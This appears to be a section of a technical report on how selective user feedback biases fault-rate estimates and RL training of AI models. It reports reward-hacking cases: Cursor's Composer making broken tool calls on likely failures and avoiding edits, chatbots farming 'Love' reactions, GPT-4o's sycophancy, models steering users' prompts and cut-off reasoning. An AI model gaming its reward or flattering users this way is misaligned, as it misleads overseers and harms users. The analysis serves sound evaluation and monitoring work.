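### How large the gains are in recent comparisons

*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) reports both kinds of test for a new method. Like Heckman's selection model, the method assumes that the errors in quality and response are jointly normal, and the simulation generated them that way. When the correlation between these errors was 0.6, the new method had a mean squared error of 1.52, compared with 3.26 to 3.61 for the four older methods. When there was no correlation, the new method did slightly worse than the best older one.

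On real data, the researchers used AUC to measure how well each model ranked liked items above disliked ones:

| Test data | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.775 |
| Yahoo | 0.682 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| KuaiRec | 0.835 | 0.836 | 0.854 |

Here the new method gained only one or two points over no correction, and ordinary weighting gained almost nothing. These results come from the method's inventors, so an independent team might find smaller gains.

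The contrast with the large improvement in 2016 is partly due to the choice of metric. Selection that depends only on quality can shift all of a model's predictions up or down without changing their order, as it does with logistic regression. Correcting such a shift lowers squared error but leaves AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order. Another difference is that the new method did not use random ratings to set its weights. An operator needs predictions at the right level to estimate the fault rate, but needs mainly the right order to choose which outputs to block.

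Zhang and colleagues measured the two separately on KuaiRand, a dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The app sometimes replaced a video in a user's feed with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The app recorded how much of each video people watched, so nobody had to decide whether to respond. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, people watched an average of 34% of a video in the normal feed and 13% when the app inserted it at random.

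The researchers compared average watch rates for 38 categories of video in the normal feed and in the randomly collected data. The rates differed by 0.194 on average, but by only 0.049 after the researchers removed the overall difference in level. The two sources already ranked the categories fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.78.

They then measured the gap in each category over nine days of random insertions and used it to correct the normal feed of the following eight days. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025. Correcting every category by the same amount left an error of 0.053. This is encouraging for an operator who wants to use one month's audit to correct the next month's ratings, although the test covered only returning users of one app over a short period. A simpler adjustment, based on each user's average, did not reliably improve the choice of the best 5, 10 or 20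 categories.

A correction can also reduce average error while making some predictions worse. *BPL* (2025) reports that a doubly robust correction on the Yahoo data made predictions much worse for the kinds of songs people usually rate, though it greatly reduced errors for songs unlike these. An AI operator should therefore test a correction separately on common and unusual requests.

### Nearly complete data

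Researchers can try to collect every label instead of sampling at random. *KuaiRec* (2022) introduced another dataset from Kuaishou, in which 1,411 users watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. Researchers train on a larger, ordinary log. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) points out that the 3,327 videos are not a random sample of the full catalogue, so a method that does well on them may do worse on the rest.

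*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) used such data to check the usual practice of testing on held-back feedback. It ranked about a hundred versions of recommendation models by this kind of test and by one using nearly complete data, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. On film ratings, τ was at most 0.43, so the two tests agreed on at most about 71% of pairs of models. On KuaiRec, τ ranged from −0.17 to −0.59, so at worst the tests agreed on about one pair in five.

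Some researchers have suggested reducing the bias by testing each model on a random subset of items. On KuaiRec, no version of this method made the correlation positive. Parajuli and colleagues caution that other features of the data may have contributed, including the treatment of watch time as a rating. Their reference data for films came from only 51 people, who judged films recommended by algorithms. The study is strong evidence against trusting held-out feedback without checking it, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from selection.

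### No comparable dataset found for language models

We found no public dataset that pairs the feedback users chose to give a language model with human labels on randomly chosen answers from the same product. One may exist, but the studies of corrections for chatbot feedback described earlier used simulated users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adds detailed annotations of feedback to two public collections of conversations. These annotations show where users reacted, but they don't rate the answers that drew no reaction.

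Having a language model label random answers would be a cheap substitute, but the model could miss the faults that matter. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revisions that a model made with and without users' feedback. When the model could fix a problem only with the feedback, language-model judges often preferred the version that still had the problem. A test based on such judges could penalise a correction for learning what users know.

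An operator can test a correction privately against a random audit that the correction does not use. In the running example, 250 random reviews would find about 25 faults, giving an estimated fault rate of 10%, plus or minus 3.7 points. That is enough to rule out the naive estimate of 35.7%, but not the 7.9% from the earlier selection model. An audit of 1,000 outputs, like the earlier one, would narrowly rule out 7.9%.

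### What to report with a corrected estimate

Readers can judge a corrected fault rate only if the operator reports how the labels were collected and what the correction assumes. The table lists what to report, with example entries for an operator who corrects this month's ratings using a k from an earlier audit.

| Item | Entry in the running example |
|---|---|
| Routes to a label | 1,400 thumbs ratings, of which 500 report a fault; 1,000 random reviews from an earlier month |
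| Propensities | 1.4% overall, 1.2% for code and 1.7% for advice; zero for background steps that users never see, which the estimate leaves out |
| Naive and corrected figures | 35.7% and 10%, with a range of 8.1% to 12.2% |
| Assumption that identifies the answer | k is still between 4.0 and 6.3, as in the earlier audit; the feedback form has not changed since |
| Value at which the conclusion changes | k = 3.15; below this, the fault rate exceeds the 15% limit |
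| Test on random labels | 250 new reviews that the correction did not use; 25 faults, or 10% ± 3.7 points |

An operator who has no random labels should state this in the last row. Zhang and colleagues also recommend separately reporting errors in level, in comparisons between categories and in the resulting decisions. An operator who uses the figures to decide whether code or advice needs more work should therefore give a corrected rate, a range for k and a turning point for each topic.

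## When a model's behaviour changes which outputs are labelled

A value of k from an earlier audit can go out of date even if the feedback form and the users stay the same. Training a model on its labels changes its outputs, and users may rate the new outputs more or less often than the old ones.

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 faults in the running example are obvious and 4,000 are hidden. Users rate 8% of the obvious faults and 0.5% of the hidden ones, which gives the usual 500 fault reports. The developer then trains the model to avoid thumbs-down ratings. The new model makes fewer obvious faults and more hidden ones, but users still rate each kind of output as before.

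| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults (8% rated) | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Hidden faults (0.5% rated) | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Ratings reporting a fault | 500 | 210 |
| Ratings reporting none (1% of sound outputs) | 900 | 880 |
| True k | 5 | 1.75 |
| Fault rate corrected with k = 5 | 10% | 4.6% |
| True fault rate | 10% | 12% |

The corrected figure more than halves while the product gets worse. Recorded features would help only if they showed which faults were hidden.

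The model can also change what users ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model can raise its measured score by leading users to submit prompts it handles well. If an assistant answers 95% of code questions and 80% of advice questions correctly, and code questions grow from 60% to 80% of requests, its overall score rises from 89% to 92% even though its accuracy on each type of question is unchanged. An operator can detect this by also calculating the score for a fixed mix of requests.

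### How Cursor's coding model avoided bad scores

The clearest published case comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into scores, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours.

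Cursor's model Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Because those examples never received a negative score, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping them as negative examples.

A second problem was harder to spot. Part of the score depended on the edits that Composer made to the user's code, and Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but its reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they have not published the new version.

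Cursor also reports A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the version it was improving with this method. Edits stayed in the user's codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These figures measure the training method as a whole rather than either fix, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

The first figure could also improve without the model's edits getting any better. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits on 600 easy requests and 40% of the edits on 400 risky ones, which is 700 of 1,000, or 70%. If the model instead asks a question on every risky request, the share of edits users keep rises to 90%, but the number they keep falls to 540. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated the figure per edit or per request.

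### Why discarded actions become more common

Policy-gradient training, a common kind of reinforcement learning, lets a model act with some randomness and scores the result. It then makes actions with positive scores more likely and actions with negative scores less likely.

Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a proper attempt half the time and a broken call the other half. An attempt succeeds 30% of the time and scores +1 for success and −1 for failure, so it averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Broken calls add nothing to the score. Training therefore makes attempts less likely, and because the two probabilities add up to 1, broken calls become more likely even though none received a positive score.

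Most versions of the method first subtract a baseline from each score, usually an average, so that the model learns from results that were better or worse than expected. Let p be the probability of an attempt, A the average score of attempts, B the average score of broken calls and b the baseline. If the developer keeps every example, the average update to the log odds of attempting is proportional to

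p(1 − p) × [(A − b) − (B − b)] = p(1 − p) × (A − B).

The baseline cancels. If the developer discards the broken calls, only the first part remains:

p(1 − p) × (A − b).

Discarding a broken call therefore has the same average effect as scoring it b. The table shows the consequences for the hard task.

| Broken calls | Baseline | Push towards attempting | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | None (b = 0) | −0.4 | More broken calls |
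| Discarded | Average over easy and hard tasks (b = 0.1) | −0.5 | More broken calls, and faster |
| Discarded | Average of attempts at this task (b = −0.4) | 0 | No change on average |
| Kept, with a score of −1 | Any | +0.6 | Fewer broken calls |

In the second row, half of the tasks are easy, with an 80% success rate and an average score of +0.6. On those tasks the push is +0.5, away from broken calls. The model would therefore learn to break its calls only on tasks where it is likely to fail, which is what Cursor observed.

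Cursor's post does not give its exact algorithm or baseline, so this calculation shows only one way the behaviour could have arisen. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model attempts each task several times in Cursor's simulated training, which makes a baseline like the one in the third row possible. A live product usually gives each user one response, so there is no group of attempts to average.

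A score of zero for doing nothing can also be deliberate. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, suggests changes as the programmer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate its training with a score of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, that is about 1% more accepted suggestions, with fewer interruptions. Zero is a reasonable score here because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas a broken tool call leaves the user's task undone.

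*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a formal setting that separates the reward from whether the model observes it. The model acts on its task and also on a monitor, which determines whether it sees the reward. A hidden reward still counts towards the goal, so an action that only hides a failure does not help the model reach it.

### Whether to discard unfinished answers

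Better-controlled evidence comes from training models to reason through maths and coding problems. Developers cap response length, and a response cut off at the cap has no final answer to score. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three ways of handling such responses when training a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap that initially cut off about 40% of responses.

To see what the calculation above would predict, suppose that 60% of finished responses are correct, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else:

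| Treatment of cut-off responses | Predicted push towards finishing | Observed share cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of both the baseline and the update | 0 | Rose steadily |
| Counted as 0 in the baseline, left out of the update | 0.24 | Between the other two |
| Counted as failures in both | 0.6 | Fell sharply |

The order matches the prediction, but the first row was worse than predicted, possibly because longer reasoning helped the responses that finished, so training lengthened all responses without penalizing those that ran over the limit.

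When cut-off responses were left out entirely, accuracy rose among finished responses but fell overall. A developer who looked only at scored responses would have thought the model was improving. The Skywork researchers consider this a form of reward hacking, raising the measured score without doing the task better. They counted cut-off responses as failures, which shortened the average response from about 12,500 tokens (word fragments) to 5,400. Accuracy was comparable when they later allowed 32,000 tokens.

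*DAPO* (2025) argues that penalising cut-off responses can punish sound reasoning merely for its length, and reports that leaving them out of the update made training more stable and improved accuracy. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues discarded all cut-off responses from a coding model, whose performance peaked early and then declined rapidly. They got better results by discarding only a random share of the non-repetitive ones. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding cut-off responses in small simulated tests and kept them in training.

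These results conflict less than they seem to, because a cut-off response may be a failure or a good answer that needed to be longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good responses reached the length cap. Discarding them removed most of the training batch and progress stopped, but the training loss did not reveal the cause. The solution was to raise the cap so that those responses could finish. Like phoning people who did not answer a survey, this obtains the missing result instead of guessing it.

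Discarding a case with a missing score is safest when the model has no influence over whether the score is missing, as with a random storage failure. If the model can cause the score to be missing, the developer should obtain it or count the case as a failure.

### Reactions that a model can provoke

A model can also learn to produce outputs that are more likely to be labelled. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with "Love", a heart emoji. About 0.1% of messages received this reaction, and the researchers counted all other messages in the training data as negative examples.

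They then trained chatbots with different weights on this prediction and compared them in an A/B test. A moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and a heavier one by 28%. From a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase would mean about 3 more reactions per 10,000 messages. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and training too hard for the reactions produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave Love reactions to close a conversation warmly, so a model could get more of them by saying goodbye, regardless of what it had said before.

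The reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten earlier chatbot versions, none of them trained directly for those reactions. This shows that the reward model is a good predictor of how often users will react, but not that the reaction rate will still track quality once a chatbot trains on it. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because users rarely give a Love reaction to a refusal.

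### When the label measures approval

Missing labels are only part of the problem, because people may approve of a bad answer. Suppose users submit a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer would please 60% of them and a flattering one 85%. If only a few users rate the answers, perfect weights could recover both percentages, but a reward model trained on them would still score the flattering answer higher, as it would if every user had rated.

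OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update's changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

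OpenAI does not attribute the failure to who gave ratings, and it gives no evidence that a more representative group would have rated differently. In the company's A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Assigning users at random allows a fair comparison of how much they like each version, but not of the versions' quality.

Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive test results. Its release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI has since said it will add one, give more weight to spot checks, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good.

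Anthropic has found a similar pattern in ratings of its model Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier on more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. It flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. For each of these three risks, the flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average.

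The thumbs-up share was well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that a user had actually acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements in a way that betrayed their own values. When a user had actually come to believe something false, the share was still above average, presumably because the user hadn't noticed. A label collected after the consequences are known may therefore measure quality better than an immediate one, but only for harms that people eventually recognise.

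The study doesn't separate users' approval from their choice to rate, because it covers only people who chose to rate. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, a standard preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. So raw thumbs ratings may be a worse training signal than the reward models developers use.

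Sharma and colleagues also found that the flagged share of rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They consider several explanations, including that better models give users fewer basic failures to complain about. If 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are flagged, and 500 unflagged ones that were complaints about basic failures disappear, the flagged share doubles from 4% to 8%, although still only 40 are flagged.

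The operator needs a different kind of label to fix the problem with approval ratings. It could ask users weeks later how the advice worked out, or have specialists judge a random sample of the advice against a written standard.

### Tracking label rates and repeating audits

An operator can watch for changes in selection by recording, for each model version and type of task, the share of outputs that are rated, contain an edit, contain a question or are left out of the training data. Cursor caught the decline in edits this way. During simulated training, its staff also noticed Composer writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and using only the terminal, and they sometimes add rewards to counter such habits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta trained conversational characters and tracked features such as length and emoji use in both the training data and the model's outputs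 after each stage.

A change in these rates is a reason to investigate, but it rarely identifies the cause. In the example at the start of this section, fault reports fell from 500 to 210 while the fault rate rose to 12%. If the model had instead improved to a fault rate of 4.2%, and users had still rated 5% of faulty outputs and 1% of sound ones, the operator would have received the same 210 fault reports, with 958 other ratings instead of 880. The two cases would look almost the same on a dashboard. A random audit of 1,000 outputs would easily distinguish them, because it would find about 120 faults if the fault rate were 12% and about 42 if it were 4.2%.

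The operator therefore needs new random reviews after each update, drawn from all requests, including those that ended in a broken call or a question. With a new version every five hours, a full audit of each would take about 34,000 reviews a week. Reviewing 30 random requests per version would take about 1,000 and give a weekly fault rate with a margin of about 1.9 points. This would catch a gradual decline but could easily miss a single bad version, because the margin for one version is 11 points. The GPT-4o episode is indirect evidence that such reviews are worth having. Testers who examined the model directly noticed something that did not show in the user metrics, although they did not work from a random sample.

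### Updating the reward model

Reward models also go out of date, because people usually compare answers from an early version of a model, and later versions give increasingly different answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more comparisons of old answers may not help. A reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly will be most accurate on the answers that were common in its training data.

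Their method retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, with each one weighted by

(new probability of answer 1 / old probability of answer 1) × (new probability of answer 2 / old probability of answer 2).

If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write the first answer and three times as likely to write the second, the comparison between the two answers gets a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. This weighting requires no new labels, but the developer must know how likely the old model was to write each answer.

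On a summarisation task with the small model Pythia 1B, ordinary training produced summaries that beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model twice during training raised that win rate to 73.6%. A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels and judged the results. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 nano doing both jobs, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

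It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. The method also changes the drift penalty to measure distance from the model's most recent version instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not require a new reward model. The researchers also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, because uneven weights make estimates unstable. With this change, a comparison a million times as likely under the new model gets only about 1.4% more weight.

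Like other weights, these weights can't supply labels for kinds of answers that the old model almost never wrote. They also assume that every sampled pair was labelled. When users choose which answers to rate, the weights would correct for changes in what the model writes but not for which answers users rate. Combining them with methods such as CausalRM would still require reliable propensity estimates.

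The alternative is to collect new data. Meta's team rebuilds part of its training set from recent conversations at every update. It uses predicted thumbs-up ratings only to select training examples, and regards their use in reinforcement learning as an open question. Cursor trains almost entirely on responses from the current model, because an ordinary policy-gradient update is correct only for those. Composer still learned to make broken calls with data this fresh, and each new batch repeated the error as long as the pipeline discarded those calls.
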